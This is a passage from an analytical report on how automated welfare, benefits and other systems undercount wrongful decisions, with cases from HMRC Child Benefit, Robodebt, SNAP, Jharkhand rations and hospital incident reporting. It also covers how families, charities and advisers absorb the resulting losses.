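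But an eligible parent may also not reply, perhaps because the letter never arrived or she gave up on the form. During the rollout, HMRC asked for return tickets, a letter from the child's school, bank statements and a summary from the family doctor. Marks doesn't separate claimants whom HMRC showed to be living abroad from those who never replied. Tomlinson said in answer to a parliamentary question that HMRC held no breakdown of the types of error and fraud among the claimants it had found non-compliant.

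Some of the findings were wrong. The number of claimants found ineligible fell from 9,600 in March to 9,300 in July as HMRC reviewed cases at claimants' request, and Marks expects the remaining reviews could lower the ineligible share by about one more percentage point. These corrections cover only claimants who asked for a review, so they don't show how many eligible families accepted the loss without asking for one.

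If, to take an invented figure, 10 per cent of the remaining 9,300 were eligible, HMRC would have wrongly suspended about 15,300 claimants, or 65 per cent of the closed cases. HMRC estimates that the rollout saved £60 million. If the savings are spread evenly over the claimants it found ineligible, about £6 million would be money that families were entitled to. At 30 per cent, these figures would rise to 73 per cent and £18 million.

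There may also be mistakes in the other direction. HMRC thinks the ineligible share was lower than in the pilot because it let people confirm their eligibility by telephone, and the National Audit Office agrees that this probably lowered the standard of evidence. Some of the 14,400 may therefore have been living abroad. An independent check of a random sample from both groups would help establish how many cases HMRC misclassified.

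Early counts from a live programme deserve caution. In January, Marks told the committee that HMRC had confirmed 17,048 claimants as eligible and 1,109, just under 5 per cent, as non-compliant. The committee's chair said this was a lot of pain to go through for 5 per cent. HMRC later found that its figures included cases it had screened but never opened, according to Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from HMRC on update on Child Benefit compliance exercise* (2026). The corrected count of eligible claimants for the end of December was 12,800.

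Even on a cautious reading, the exercise probably stopped payments to thousands of people who had left the country. HMRC had also considered asking every claimant to reconfirm their eligibility from time to time, which would have troubled far more families. Since March 2026 it has run the payroll check first and given claimants at least a month to reply before suspending payments. By 27 July it had closed about 650 of almost 4,100 new cases and found the claimant ineligible in nearly half of those it closed. If cases in which the claimant doesn't reply again take longest to close, that share will rise, and it will be open to the same doubt about what a failure to reply means.

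### Calls, complaints and compensation

HMRC told the auditors that complaints and compensation had remained low. By April 2026 it had paid £3,200 in compensation to 51 claimants, an average of about £63. They were about 0.4 per cent of the roughly 14,000 eligible claimants whose payments it had stopped.

Some of the other 99.6 per cent may also have been harmed. HMRC offered compensation where claimants could show financial loss or distress, and it told the auditors that complaints are a main factor in such payments. Claimants therefore had to know that compensation existed, make a case for it and think a sum of this size worth the trouble. Most families had by then received their backdated money, which removed the main reason to complain.

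Backdated payments don't undo everything that happens while a family waits. At 2026–27 rates, a family with two children receives £44.95 a week, so an eight-week suspension leaves it about £360 short. Savings, an overdraft or a relative may have covered the gap, and none of these appears in HMRC's figures. HMRC could not tell the auditors how long families had waited on average. Based on Marks's monthly table, about 1,600 of the 14,400 eligible claimants were still without confirmation at the end of December.

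The low figures are weak evidence that few families suffered a large and lasting loss, since a claimant who lost her home over the suspension would have had strong reason to seek compensation. They provide no evidence about the smaller losses of money, time and sleep that a family may decide not to pursue.

Telephone calls were a much better warning sign. HMRC handled more than 22,500 calls from claimants in the first rollout between August 2025 and February 2026, almost one for every enquiry. Weekly calls rose from a number equivalent to 4 per cent of active enquiries in the week of 15 September to 19 per cent in the week of 3 November. Complaints about Child Benefit as a whole did not increase over the period, so a manager who watched only complaints would have seen nothing unusual.

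A change in the number of calls shows a change in the effort people are making, well before any of them reaches a tribunal. Calls don't give the number of wrongful suspensions, because one parent may ring five times and an ineligible claimant may ring to argue. HMRC had no direct measures or targets for claimants' experience during the rollout, and the National Audit Office recommended that it monitor that experience alongside its compliance results.

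The rollout depended on that effort. An internal HMRC report, which The Detail obtained through a freedom of information request, justified immediate suspension partly on the grounds that it would have the effect of "prompting customers to contact us". In effect, HMRC relied mainly on claimants' persistence to find its own mistakes. The late payroll check reduced this dependence for employees, but payroll records don't cover the self-employed, so self-employed parents still had to prove the mistake themselves.

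### Robodebt and the 1 per cent error rate

The official error rate for Australia's Robodebt scheme used a definition of error that missed the main fault. The Department of Human Services designed the scheme to recover welfare overpayments going back to the 2010–11 financial year, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024). It ran from July 2015 to November 2019 and raised $1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, as Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude* reported.

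Welfare payments depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but the tax office supplied income for the whole year. The program's fault was to spread the yearly income evenly across the fortnights and compare the result with what the person had declared.

Suppose a student earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year and nothing for the other half. She claims a benefit of $500 a fortnight only while she has no work, and she reports everything correctly. Averaging gives her an income of $1,000 in every fortnight. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above $100, the program calculates that she was entitled to only $50 a fortnight. Over 13 fortnights on the benefit, that produces a debt of $5,850, although she owes nothing. The amounts are invented, but the scheme used this method.

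The minister responsible quoted an error rate of about 1 per cent without explaining what it covered. The statisticians Trewin, Fisher and Cressie (2023) write in *The Robodebt Tragedy* that it referred to clerical data-entry errors. Under that definition, the student's debt contains no error, because everyone entered the right numbers.

The statisticians arrive at a very different rate. The department carried out about a million reviews, of which 81 per cent led to a debt. It used averaging to raise about 567,000 of those debts, and in 2020 the government conceded that some 470,000 of them were false. The false debts were roughly 80 per cent of the averaged debts, 58 per cent of all the debts and 47 per cent of all the reviews, so the choice of denominator can nearly halve the rate. A later minister put the false-positive rate at 27 per cent or more, which Trewin and colleagues think is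 much too low.

The 80 per cent figure is best understood as the share of averaged debts that the state could not justify. According to an overview of the report by the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, the government reduced to zero every debt based wholly or partly on averaging. Some people with these debts may have been overpaid at some point, but averaging could not show by how much.

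Silence counted against people more than in the Child Benefit case. The public policy scholar Don Moynihan explains in *Robodebt* that the system treated people who didn't respond as having accepted the debt, and officials then took this acceptance as confirmation that the algorithm was accurate. Even a response could count as agreement. The website showed a long legal text with a "Next" button at the end, and people who clicked it to find out how to object thereby admitted the overpayment and consented to a repayment plan.

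Objecting through official channels was hard. For some periods the department's letters had no contact number, and they didn't explain how it had calculated the debt, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. Recipients had to upload payslips and bank statements, sometimes for jobs they had left years before. The news site Mamamia reported that the scheme wrongfully recovered more than $750 million from 381,000 people, and that some of them borrowed money or sold their cars to pay. Once paid, a wrongful debt is hard to tell from a correct one in an agency's accounts.

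When staff looked at each discrepancy, the earlier process produced about 20,000 cases a year. The number of debts rose steeply under the scheme, and its supporters took this as a sign that welfare fraud was more common than they had thought. A high rate of false positives would have produced the same rise, but nobody in government officially suggested that explanation. Trewin and colleagues also point out that the system seemed to generate demands but never credits. Cressie has shown that averaging predictably produces such a bias when incomes are uneven. Checking whether the system's mistakes ran in both directions could therefore have exposed the fault early, without waiting for complaints.

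Appeals did expose the problem, but slowly. Moynihan describes a series of tribunal cases that questioned whether the scheme was lawful, an investigation by the national ombudsman, and two Senate inquiries. Criticism was already heavy by the end of 2016, yet the department kept raising debts solely from averaged income until November 2019. During those three years, the scheme's reversal rate reflected only the people who fought their debts. The far larger number of false debts became visible only when the government stopped defending the method.

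### Rates that come from reviewing the files

An agency can find errors without waiting for objections if it reopens its own files. Michigan's unemployment agency introduced an automated system called MiDAS in 2013 and for about two years let it issue fraud findings without human review. People who didn't answer a questionnaire in time could receive a fraud finding by default, and the agency sent many questionnaires to online accounts that former claimants no longer checked. When the agency later reviewed 22,427 of the fully automated findings, it reversed about 93 per cent.

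That rate doesn't depend on who appealed, so it is far better evidence than a count of successful appeals. But it applies only to the finding of fraud. Some of the people cleared of fraud may still have been overpaid by mistake, and the review did not cover eligible workers whose claims the agency had turned down.

SNAP, the American food stamp programme, is checked more regularly. Every month, state reviewers examine a random sample of households that receive benefits, whether or not anyone has complained, and federal staff re-examine some of the cases. For the 2024 fiscal year, the Department of Agriculture put the national payment error rate at 10.93 per cent of benefits, with 9.26 per cent in overpayments and 1.67 per cent in underpayments. The rate excludes errors below a small dollar threshold.

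This rate includes underpayments, so it is broader than the British figure for Child Benefit. But its denominator is the money paid to households on the programme, which leaves out any family that a state wrongly refuses. A state that turned away more eligible families could even report a lower payment error rate, if those families had complicated incomes that are easy to get wrong.

The department measures refusals separately, through the case and procedural error rate. Reviewers draw a second sample from households that a state has refused, suspended or removed from the programme. This check is valuable, but it counts cases rather than dollars, and it treats a correct refusal as an error if the state followed the wrong procedure or sent a faulty notice. It therefore can't be added to the payment error rate or show how much food assistance eligible families lost. A reader who wants to know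 about wrongful refusals needs this second rate and the share of it that is procedural.

### What a low appeal rate can prove

Where nobody reviews a random sample, operators often point to how few people appeal. Suppose an agency refuses 100,000 benefit claims. People appeal 1,000 of the refusals, and a tribunal reverses 500. Assume for simplicity that the tribunal is always right. The agency then knows that 500 of its refusals were wrong and 500 were right, but it doesn't know how many of the other 99,000 were wrong.

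If all of those were correct, the error rate is 0.5 per cent. If all of them were wrong, it is 99.5 per cent. With *N* decisions, *A* appeals and *R* reversals, the limits are:

*R*/*N* ≤ error rate ≤ (*N* − *A* + *R*)/*N*

The two limits differ by (*N* − *A*)/*N*, the share of decisions that nobody appealed. In the example, this is 99 percentage points. More reversals would raise both limits, but only more appeals or other evidence can narrow the gap.

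An agency that quotes an error rate of 0.5 per cent assumes that every unappealed decision was correct, while a critic who quotes the reversal rate of 50 per cent assumes that appealed decisions are typical of the rest. Neither assumption is well supported. A weaker assumption, that unappealed decisions are no more likely to be wrong than appealed ones, lowers the upper limit on the error rate to 50 per cent. This is sensible if people appeal mainly when they have a strong case. It fails if the people with the strongest cases are too ill, too busy or too confused by the letter to appeal, or if a relative has already helped them through the month.

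American health insurance provides a real example. The research organisation KFF found that insurers selling plans through the federal marketplace, HealthCare.gov, denied 19 per cent of claims from in-network providers in 2023. Patients appealed fewer than 1 per cent of the denials, and insurers reversed 44 per cent of the appealed denials.

The reversals therefore amount to less than half of 1 per cent of all denials. Even if the appeal decisions were right, these figures are consistent with a share of wrongful denials anywhere from under 0.5 per cent to over 99 per cent, though both extremes are implausible. The figures also miss an important kind of informal help: a doctor's billing office may correct a claim and resubmit it, which can get the treatment paid for without an appeal. And because the insurers decided these appeals themselves, upholding a denial doesn't prove it was correct.

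A small random review narrows the range far more, without requiring claimants to call. In the example of the 100,000 refusals, suppose independent reviewers examine 400 of the 99,000 files without an appeal and find that 40 of the decisions were wrong. The estimated error rate among those files is then 10 per cent, with a margin of about 3 percentage points. Adding the 500 known errors gives an overall rate of between about 7.5 and 13.3 per cent. The review has cut the range from 99 percentage points to about 6.

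## Finding the families, charities and advisers who absorb failures

A random review of files can estimate how many decisions were wrong, but the files seldom show how people coped in the meantime. In the invented benefits case, a reviewer would find the mistaken match in the file, but somebody would have to ask the claimant to learn that the sister paid the rent.

A few dozen interviews can identify the main sources of informal help. The interviewer asks each person where they turned first and where they went each time help ran out. Researchers can then check which of these helpers keep records. The order matters because helpers who keep records tend to come late, so their figures miss people who had already received enough help elsewhere. A food bank's figures, for example, leave out people whose families had already bought them enough food.

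### The order in which people ask for help

Alexander (2022), in *The Ultimate Safety Net?*, used a method that suits this task. She interviewed 50 working-age social housing tenants in South West England in 2015 and 2016. She and each tenant drew a map of the people in the tenant's life and marked the help that passed in each direction. She didn't tell the tenants that she was particularly interested in money, so that they would bring it up themselves. Forty-six of the 50 described giving or receiving money for basic living costs. Of these, 24 did both, 19 only received and 3 only gave.

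Trouble with benefits was a common reason. Of the 45 tenants who claimed means-tested benefits, 31 had experienced a problem with them in the past year. For 17, a reassessment or an administrative delay had stopped or reduced a payment, and people waited between a week and six months for a decision. Alexander doesn't say how many of these problems involved automation, so her findings show what people do when payments stop for any reason.

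Most tenants first tried to manage within their own household, then went to relatives and friends. Those with few people to ask used credit cards and overdrafts, sold furniture or turned off the heating. Tenants turned to charity last, and one man went to a food bank only when everyone he knew was short of money too.

The same exercise for another system would produce a different list, but most lists will include some of these helpers:

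| Helper | What they absorb | Record they keep | Who is missing from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relatives, friends, neighbours | Rent, meals, care, a spare room | Usually none | Everyone, unless somebody asks |
| Food banks and other charities | Food, fuel, small grants | Parcels or vouchers, often with a reason | People whom relatives helped, and people with no charity nearby |
| Advisers and lawyers | Letters, calls, appeals | Case files | People who never sought advice |
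| Shopkeepers and local agents | Goods handed over despite a failed check | Stock and sales records that may hide the help | People whom the agent turned away |
| Emergency services | Staff time | Incident logs | Cases that a crew dealt with and didn't log |
| Support groups | Listening, advice | Members' accounts | People who don't know the group exists |

Some people don't appear even in the first row. Nine of Alexander's tenants knowingly claimed less than they were entitled to, several of them to avoid a reassessment that might disrupt their income. One woman asked her family for rent money before she would apply for housing benefit. An agency has no decision on file for a claim that was never made, so even a perfect review of its decisions would miss the loss.

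### Relatives who lend money and provide care

One tenant's income suddenly fell to £71 a week. Her mother and daughters helped her get by until a tribunal found that the drop was a mistake and awarded her the missing money. The tribunal's decision records the error, but it wouldn't normally mention her mother and daughters.

Three tenants told Alexander that civil servants had explicitly advised them to ask family and friends for money while their benefits were reduced or stopped. Although there are only three such accounts, they suggest that some officials knew about this informal help and relied on it.

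The Australian Robodebt scheme also pushed costs onto families. Context's *Australian Robodebt scandal shows the risk of rule by algorithm* describes Melanie Klieve, a spa supervisor who was told in 2016 that she owed about A$2,500. The agency cut her welfare payments to recover the money. Klieve sold her car and asked her parents for a loan, and the Salvation Army gave her food and petrol vouchers. Charities usually count the vouchers they give out, but parents rarely record their help, and the record of a car sale doesn't show why the owner sold. Another claimant, Nathan Kearney, left his shared house in Brisbane and moved back in with his parents, hundreds of miles away. He says it took him five years to get back on his feet.

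Relatives may also have to provide care that an automated system has cut. In 2016 Arkansas replaced nurses' assessments with an algorithm that decided how many hours of home care disabled people received through Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. The algorithm scored survey answers by fixed rules, so it wasn't AI in the strict sense. According to Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017), the people who sued the state alleged that the change had cut their hours by an average of 43 per cent.

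*The People vs Artificial Intelligence*, a personal blog, reports that Bradley Ledgerwood, who has cerebral palsy, had his care cut from 56 hours a week to 32. His mother had already given up a well-paid job to look after him, and the paid care gave her relief. If she filled the whole gap, she took on 24 more hours of care a week, or about 1,250 a year. The blog is a weak source and this is an upper estimate, but those hours would appear as a saving in the state's spending figures.

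A family's help often costs other households money too. Tenants in Alexander's study called these costs "ripple effects". One woman's father gave her £50 a month to help cover a cut in her housing benefit, until her parents were going without things. One man lent his mother money and later learned that she was short because she had lent to his brother. An analyst who interviews only the claimant will therefore miss part of the cost.

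Alexander's numbers can't be generalized to all claimants. She didn't ask everyone the same questions, people who already exchanged help were more likely to volunteer, and she heard only one side of each relationship. She also left out people she considered too vulnerable to interview, who probably had the smallest networks. Her study is good evidence of what kinds of help exist and in what order people use them, but not of how common each kind is.

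### Food banks and Universal Credit

Charities keep figures, and British food banks have some of the best. But such figures are hard to interpret, as the example of Universal Credit, a monthly benefit that replaced six older ones, shows.

For claimants who work for an employer, software that follows fixed rules adjusts each payment using the earnings the employer reports to the tax authority. For *Universal Credit*, Bennett, Currie and Podoletz (2024) interviewed 44 claimants in Scotland and found that wrong earnings data produced wrong payments. One woman's employer reported no earnings one month and double the next. The benefits department wouldn't accept another claimant's payslips as proof and told her to wait for the tax authority to update its data. Such disputes took around two months to resolve, and some people borrowed money or went to food banks in the meantime. The team recruited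 partly through food banks and community centres, so the interviews can't show how often this happens.

The Trussell Trust, which runs Britain's largest food bank network, studied 38 food banks in areas where the full version of Universal Credit had been running for at least a year. Their use rose by 52 per cent in the 12 months after the rollout. For comparison, the charity drew random groups of 38 from 247 food banks in areas that had had the full version for no more than three months or not at all. It gave each one a made-up start date and repeated this more than 20 times. The average rise in these groups was 13 per cent.

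If Universal Credit caused the whole difference, it would explain about a quarter of demand at those 38 food banks by the end of the year (39 of every 152 parcels). But the government didn't choose the early areas at random, and they may have differed in ways that also affect hunger, so Full Fact's *Is Universal Credit driving people to food banks?* describes the result as a correlation.

Reeves and Loopstra (2020), in *The continuing effects of welfare reform on food bank use*, followed 2,646 postcode districts month by month from August 2015 to December 2017. They compared each district with itself over time, which removes any lasting difference between rich and poor places, and adjusted for unemployment claims, the season and the general upward trend. When the share of households on Universal Credit rose by 1 percentage point, the share receiving a food parcel rose by 0.011 percentage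 points, about 7 per cent of the usual monthly level.

They estimated from a related model that Universal Credit accounted for about 7.5 per cent of the people the network helped in November 2017. This estimate is compatible with the much higher figure for the 38 food banks because it covers the whole country, including the many areas that still lacked the full version of the benefit. The link grew stronger the longer the benefit had been running in a district, which suggests that early problems were not the only cause.

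But neither figure measures errors. The government designed the benefit so that claimants waited six weeks for their first payment, or five from February 2018. A family that runs out of food in week four has suffered harm even though the software worked as intended. Benefit levels also confound the figures. Low income was the most common reason for referral in 2017–18, at 28 per cent, and within that group the number of people whose benefits didn't cover essentials was growing fast. Delays accounted for 24 per cent of referrals and changes to benefits for 18 per cent.

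Even those last two categories mix failures with policy. "Benefit delays" can include a lost claim, and "benefit changes" can include a lawful sanction. The professional who refers someone chooses the reason, and none of the main categories is for agency mistakes. Adding that option to a food bank's form would produce far more useful evidence about a faulty system than counting parcels can.

One of Reeves and Loopstra's results comes closer to measuring the effect of automation. A later version of Universal Credit, called Full Service, moved applications and updates online. When it started in a district, the share of households receiving parcels rose by 0.019 percentage points, compared with an earlier average of 0.15 per cent. The increase remained after they adjusted for the number of claimants. The result doesn't separate software errors from trouble with online forms, and district figures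 can't prove that the people collecting parcels were on Universal Credit.

### Advisers and lawyers who correct decisions

Advisers learn more about the cause of a failure than food banks do, because they have to find out what went wrong to fix it. In Michigan, a woman who had been too ill to work for eight years applied for Medicaid after losing her private insurance, and the state refused her. An attorney helped her overturn the refusal and traced it to an IT error, according to KFF Health News' *Deloitte-run systems denied Medicaid to disabled people*. Without the attorney's file, she might look like an applicant who didn't qualify at first and later did.

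During the Arkansas lawsuit, Legal Aid of Arkansas learned of a fault that no individual claimant could have seen. The company installing the algorithm had failed to account properly for diabetes and cerebral palsy, which reduced the care hours of hundreds of people (The Markup, 2020). The Markup reported that many people's hours fell sharply, and that only some of the cuts were errors. A count of coding errors would therefore leave out people who lost care while the algorithm was working as designed.

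Legal Aid had an early sign of trouble in 2016, when severely disabled clients began to call "en masse", according to a press report that the AI Incident Database reproduces. Some were lying in their own waste or skipping meals. By contrast, one of the database's entries for home-care algorithms, incident 603, is dated July 2021 and contains a single report. That entry combines the Arkansas cuts with the case of a man whose care another algorithm had reduced in 2008.

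Arkansas later replaced the algorithm with a new assessment tool, and three people who lost needed care under it for several months sued in 2019. *Disabled Arkansans obtain settlement, program improvements in lawsuit against DHS officials* (Albarado, 2023) reports that the state paid $460,000 and agreed to change how people appeal. The state must also report appeals to Legal Aid every quarter, which gives Legal Aid a regular official count to compare with the failures it hears about from clients.

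Advisers' files are also biased, because they include only people who knew where to go and had a problem the adviser could take on. Some people get advice elsewhere. Two claimants whom Bennett and colleagues interviewed mentioned Facebook groups where people on Universal Credit help one another. These groups may be the only place where a widespread fault first shows up as a pattern.

*Problematizing the 'family' in welfare and social services data systems* (2025) warns that as agencies hand more of their work to automated systems and AI tools, experienced advisers find it harder to tell whether a person is receiving the right benefits. If advisers report fewer errors, it could therefore be because they can no longer recognise them.

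Appeals don't always work either. Nebraska cut many disabled people's home care after introducing an assessment system that relies on an algorithm, according to a lawsuit described in National Health Law Program's *Nebraskan with Disabilities, Backed by Four Nonprofits, Sues State*. Flatwater Free Press' *Benefits slashed* reported that by the end of January, 238 families had appealed to the department that made the decisions, and it had reversed none of those decisions. The department could cite the lack of reversals as proof that its assessments were accurate. The parents of one disabled man were making up for much of the missing support themselves, and his father asked what would happen if they weren't there.

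### Ration dealers in Jharkhand

The person who absorbs a failure may work for the scheme that caused it. India's public distribution system supplies subsidised grain to about 800 million people through local dealers. The state government in Jharkhand began requiring a biometric check, usually a fingerprint, before a dealer could hand over a ration. Fingerprint matching is automated pattern recognition, though few people would call it AI. It tends to fail for manual workers and older people whose fingertips have worn smooth.

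Karthik Muralidharan, Paul Niehaus and Sandip Sukhtankar tested the reform in a field experiment covering 132 administrative blocks, 87 of which received the checks first. By early 2017, the checks had made it harder for vulnerable people to get their grain and had not reduced theft by dealers. Jean Drèze and others had reached much the same conclusion, which they called "pain without gain", from an earlier survey of 890 households.

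Drèze's *Balancing corruption and exclusion* gives the example of a widow whose fingerprints the ration dealer's machine won't read. The dealer gives her rice anyway, because the government supplies grain for every card and he isn't paying for it. He is an informal backstop, but the electronic record shows her ration as still in his stock.

In July 2017 the government began to deduct such grain from the dealers' next delivery. According to its records, the average dealer in the areas with the earlier checks held more than 7.7 tonnes, about a month's supply. Dealers had probably sold much of this illegally, but some may have gone to people like the widow, and the records didn't show which grain was stolen and which was used to help. Under the new rule, a dealer who helped her would pay for the rice himself.

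In the first month, another 1.6 million people in those areas, or 13 per cent of all beneficiaries, received no ration. Over four months, about half of the reduction in deliveries came out of cardholders' rations rather than dealers' stocks. The government then suspended the policy for almost a year.

The researchers disagree about what this achieved. Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2025), in *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs*, conclude that corruption fell, but that 1.5 to 2 million legitimate beneficiaries lost access at some point. Drèze replies that the fall was temporary and mostly recovered grain that had gone missing earlier, and points out that the fall didn't come from the randomised part of the study. The two sides largely agree on the harm to cardholders.

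Officials can also count failures as successes, as they did in Jharkhand. In 2017 the state cancelled hundreds of thousands of ration cards that were not linked to a biometric identity number and announced the removal of "fake" cards as an achievement. The experiment's survey found that at most 3 per cent of cards were fake. Most of the cancelled cards belonged to real households, which tended to be poorer and less educated than others.

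### Fire crews and chatbot support groups

Public services are more likely than families to record how a failure affects them. In San Francisco, driverless cars, which are AI in the strict sense, stopped in front of fire engines and drove into emergency scenes. In January 2023, a fire crew broke the front window of a car run by Cruise to keep it from driving over their hoses. The fire department kept its own log of these events, which Mission Local published, and by early August it held 55 reports for that year.

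The collision reports that companies had to send to the state were a poor guide to this problem, because a stationary car can block a fire engine without a collision. The log doesn't give the distance driven, so a rise in entries needn't mean that the cars got worse, but it does record a burden on people who were neither passengers nor customers. Since July 2026, a California law has allowed police to issue a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic rule, and the company must pass it on to the state. If a crew drives round the obstacle, the incident may still go unrecorded outside the crew's own log.

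The Human Line Project supports people harmed by chatbots and their families, and collects their accounts. Etienne Brisson, a Canadian, founded it in 2025 after a relative had a breakdown following long conversations with ChatGPT. Many of the accounts describe a crisis that a parent or partner handled at home, and such cases seldom reach the news.

Such a collection can't show how often harm occurs, because people choose to join and nobody knows how many others had similar experiences. A group's members may also blame the chatbot for an illness that began earlier. The collection is more useful for learning what kinds of harm occur and who deals with them. An analyst could then ask a random sample of users and their relatives about the same kinds of events.

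### When an absorbed failure counts as harm

Someone could object that this help shows the wider system working, and that there is no harm to count if nobody lost their home. Families have always lent one another money, charities exist to feed people, and engineers count it a success when a backup takes over from a failed part. Alexander's tenants often valued the help they exchanged and said it brought them closer.

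The comparison with a backup is imperfect. An engineer chooses a backup, pays for it and logs each time it runs, but the sister in the benefits case never agreed to guarantee the agency's payments, and the agency doesn't know what she spent. Her loan prevented an eviction, but she bore the cost instead of the agency. Some of Alexander's tenants also said that borrowing had damaged their relationships, so closeness doesn't reliably offset the cost.

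A fair count therefore has three parts:

- The residual loss to the user: money, time, health or rights that the help did not restore.
- The cost to the absorber: whatever the helper spent or gave up because of the failure.
- The added risk when help runs out: the chance that either of them will meet a later problem with less to fall back on.

Each person's position should be compared with what it would have been without the failure. This excludes help that the sister would have given anyway. It also prevents double counting, because a loan reduces the borrower's shortfall by the same amount that it adds to the lender's.

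This example adds a few more invented details to the benefits case. The agency withholds $1,200 over four weeks, then pays all of it, and the woman returns her sister's $900. The woman spends six hours on hold and two more looking for documents, and pays $42 in late fees and call charges. The sister, who put her groceries on a credit card that month, pays $18 in interest and spends three hours rearranging her bills.

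| | Woman | Sister | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short of cash during the four weeks | $300 | $900 | $1,200 |
| Lasting cost after repayment | $42 | $18 | $60 |
| Time lost | 8 hours | 3 hours | 11 hours |

During the four weeks, the two are $1,200 short between them. Adding the sister's $900 to that would give $2,100 and count the $900 twice. Once the agency has paid and the woman has repaid the loan, the shortage is over and the lasting loss is $60 and 11 hours. If the agency never pays, the cost is $1,260, whichever of them bears the $1,200.

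Suppose that without her savings the sister has a 1 in 50 chance of being unable to repair her car that month, which would cost her $500 in wages. This estimated risk adds $10 to the expected cost. If she does lose the wages, the count should include the $500 instead of the $10.

Reporting money and hours separately is usually better, since people can dispute any hourly value. At $15 an hour, the lost time would be worth $165, almost three times the lasting financial cost. An agency that reimbursed only bank charges would therefore leave out most of the loss. Distress should be included too, but describing it is safer than putting a dollar value on it.

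Each failure can also cost more when many happen at once. A woman whose payments stop can borrow from her sister, unless the same faulty check has stopped her sister's payments too. Poor people's relatives are often poor as well and depend on the same agencies. An average cost per absorbed failure, measured in a quiet month, may therefore be far too low for a month in which a system fails thousands of people in one town.

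### People with nobody to ask

Without a relative or savings, the woman in the example would have faced the whole $1,200 shortage alone and might have been evicted. One of Alexander's tenants, an unemployed mother of three, went through the people on her map and explained why she couldn't ask any of them. She paid her rent with a credit card she had obtained while still working, and thought she would otherwise have lost her home. The same error does more damage to people with less to fall back on, and an average over all claimants hides this difference.

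It is less clear whether the records are more likely to include severe losses, although these are harder to overlook. In September 2017, Santoshi Kumari, an 11-year-old girl in Jharkhand, died after prolonged hunger. The state had cancelled her family's ration card. Her death made national headlines, but the many families who lost a card and borrowed grain from neighbours did not.

But people often need help to get a loss recorded. The fault in Arkansas came to light because clients knew to call Legal Aid. Similarly, Reeves and Loopstra found that for the same rise in new Universal Credit claims, food parcels rose about four times as much in districts with one of the network's food banks as in districts without one. They think hunger in the other districts stayed hidden, though independent food banks may have relieved some of it.

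This evidence suggests that people with relatives often go unrecorded because the relatives settle the matter, while people who depend on a charity or an adviser are more likely to appear in somebody's files. People with no such help may be the least visible until something terrible happens. No study cited here measures these reporting rates directly. Interviewers who recruit through food banks or advice centres will mostly miss people without help, so an agency that wants to find them should contact a random sample from its own list of stopped payments and visit those who don't reply.

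## Checking incident reports against independent reviews: hospitals and medical devices

A random sample can also show how complete an official record is. Reviewers look for harm in the sample without relying on reports, then check whether the record contains each event they found. The record's capture rate is the share of these events that it contains.

The reviewers must not start from the incident reports, or they will mostly find what staff have already reported. They should define harm before they begin. They also have to match events one by one, because the hospital and the reviewers may each record 50 events without recording the same ones.

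Hospitals suit this method because staff keep notes on every patient, whether or not anything goes wrong, and outside doctors can read the notes later. The hospital studies below concern medical care in general, not AI.

### The inspector general's review of 770 patients

The Office of Inspector General at the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG) has done this twice for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme for older and some disabled people. *Adverse Events in Hospitals* (2022) describes the second search for harm, which began with a random sample of 800 of the nearly 1.1 million Medicare patients who left hospital in October 2018. HHS OIG dropped 30 of them because their hospitals were under investigation or couldn't supply complete records.

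Nurses screened the records of the other 770 patients for "triggers", meaning clinical clues such as a fall. Doctors then read the records in which the nurses suspected harm, and the records of every patient who had returned to hospital within 30 days. They found 299 harm events, and a quarter of the patients had suffered at least one.

The definition was broad, covering any harm from medical care, or from a failure to provide it, that was serious enough to need treatment. The harm was temporary in 62 per cent of the 299 events. The doctors judged that better care could have prevented 43 per cent of the events. Most of the others happened although staff had followed proper procedures, as when a patient has an allergic reaction that nobody could have foreseen, so many of the events did not involve a failure.

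In 2023 HHS OIG asked the hospitals whether each event had entered an incident reporting system or any other surveillance system. It published the results in July 2025 as HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*. The answers came from 154 hospitals and covered 266 of the 299 events, according to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*:

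| Outcome | Events | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Captured | 94 | 35% |
| Not captured | about 130 | 49% |
| Unclear | about 42 | 16% |

The title of the 2025 report gives a cautious estimate, because it counts none of the unclear events as missing. If all of them were missing, hospitals failed to capture 65 per cent of events, so the capture rate is between 35 and 51 per cent. Including the 33 events for which no hospital answered widens the range to between 31 and 57 per cent. Sampling error adds roughly 6 percentage points in either direction, and somewhat more because one patient often suffered several events.

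It also matters whether a figure counts events or patients. Fierce Healthcare wrote that 299 of the 770 patients had suffered harm, which would be 39 per cent. But 299 was the number of harmful events, and 25 per cent of the patients were harmed.

Hospitals were no more likely to capture events that prolonged a stay, caused permanent harm or contributed to a death than events that caused temporary harm. They were more likely to miss harm from surgery and other procedures. Teaching hospitals missed more than others, possibly because they provide more complex care.

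### Why staff left events out

HHS OIG asked the hospitals to explain the missing events. TechTarget's *Half of patient safety events, patient harms go unreported* lists the main answers:

| Reason | Share of missed events |
|---|---|
| Staff did not consider the event to be harm | 46% |
| Staff could not tell it apart from the patient's illness | 20% |
| The hospital did not normally record such events | 16% |
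| The hospital's systems should have captured it but did not | 8% |
| It came to light after the patient had gone home | 4% |

Fierce Healthcare gives 18 per cent rather than 16 for events that hospitals did not normally record. On either figure, fewer than one in ten missed events resulted from a simple failure of the reporting system. Staff mostly regarded the missed events as known complications or side effects, and therefore as part of normal care. HHS OIG attributes the misses to narrow definitions of harm, which also vary between hospitals. Its own definition includes harm "regardless of preventability, severity or cause" (quoted in BenefitsPRO, 2025).

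Part of the gap between incident reports and independent reviews comes from disagreement over what counts as harm. Staff did not consider about 60 of the 266 events in the benchmark to be harm. Excluding those events would leave 206 and raise the capture rate from 35 to 46 per cent, but 112 events would still be missing or in doubt.

A narrow definition doesn't reduce the harm. A patient who spends three extra days in hospital with a known complication loses those days whether or not the hospital counts the complication. An AI company could lower its error count in the same way by classing wrong answers as known limitations of the product.

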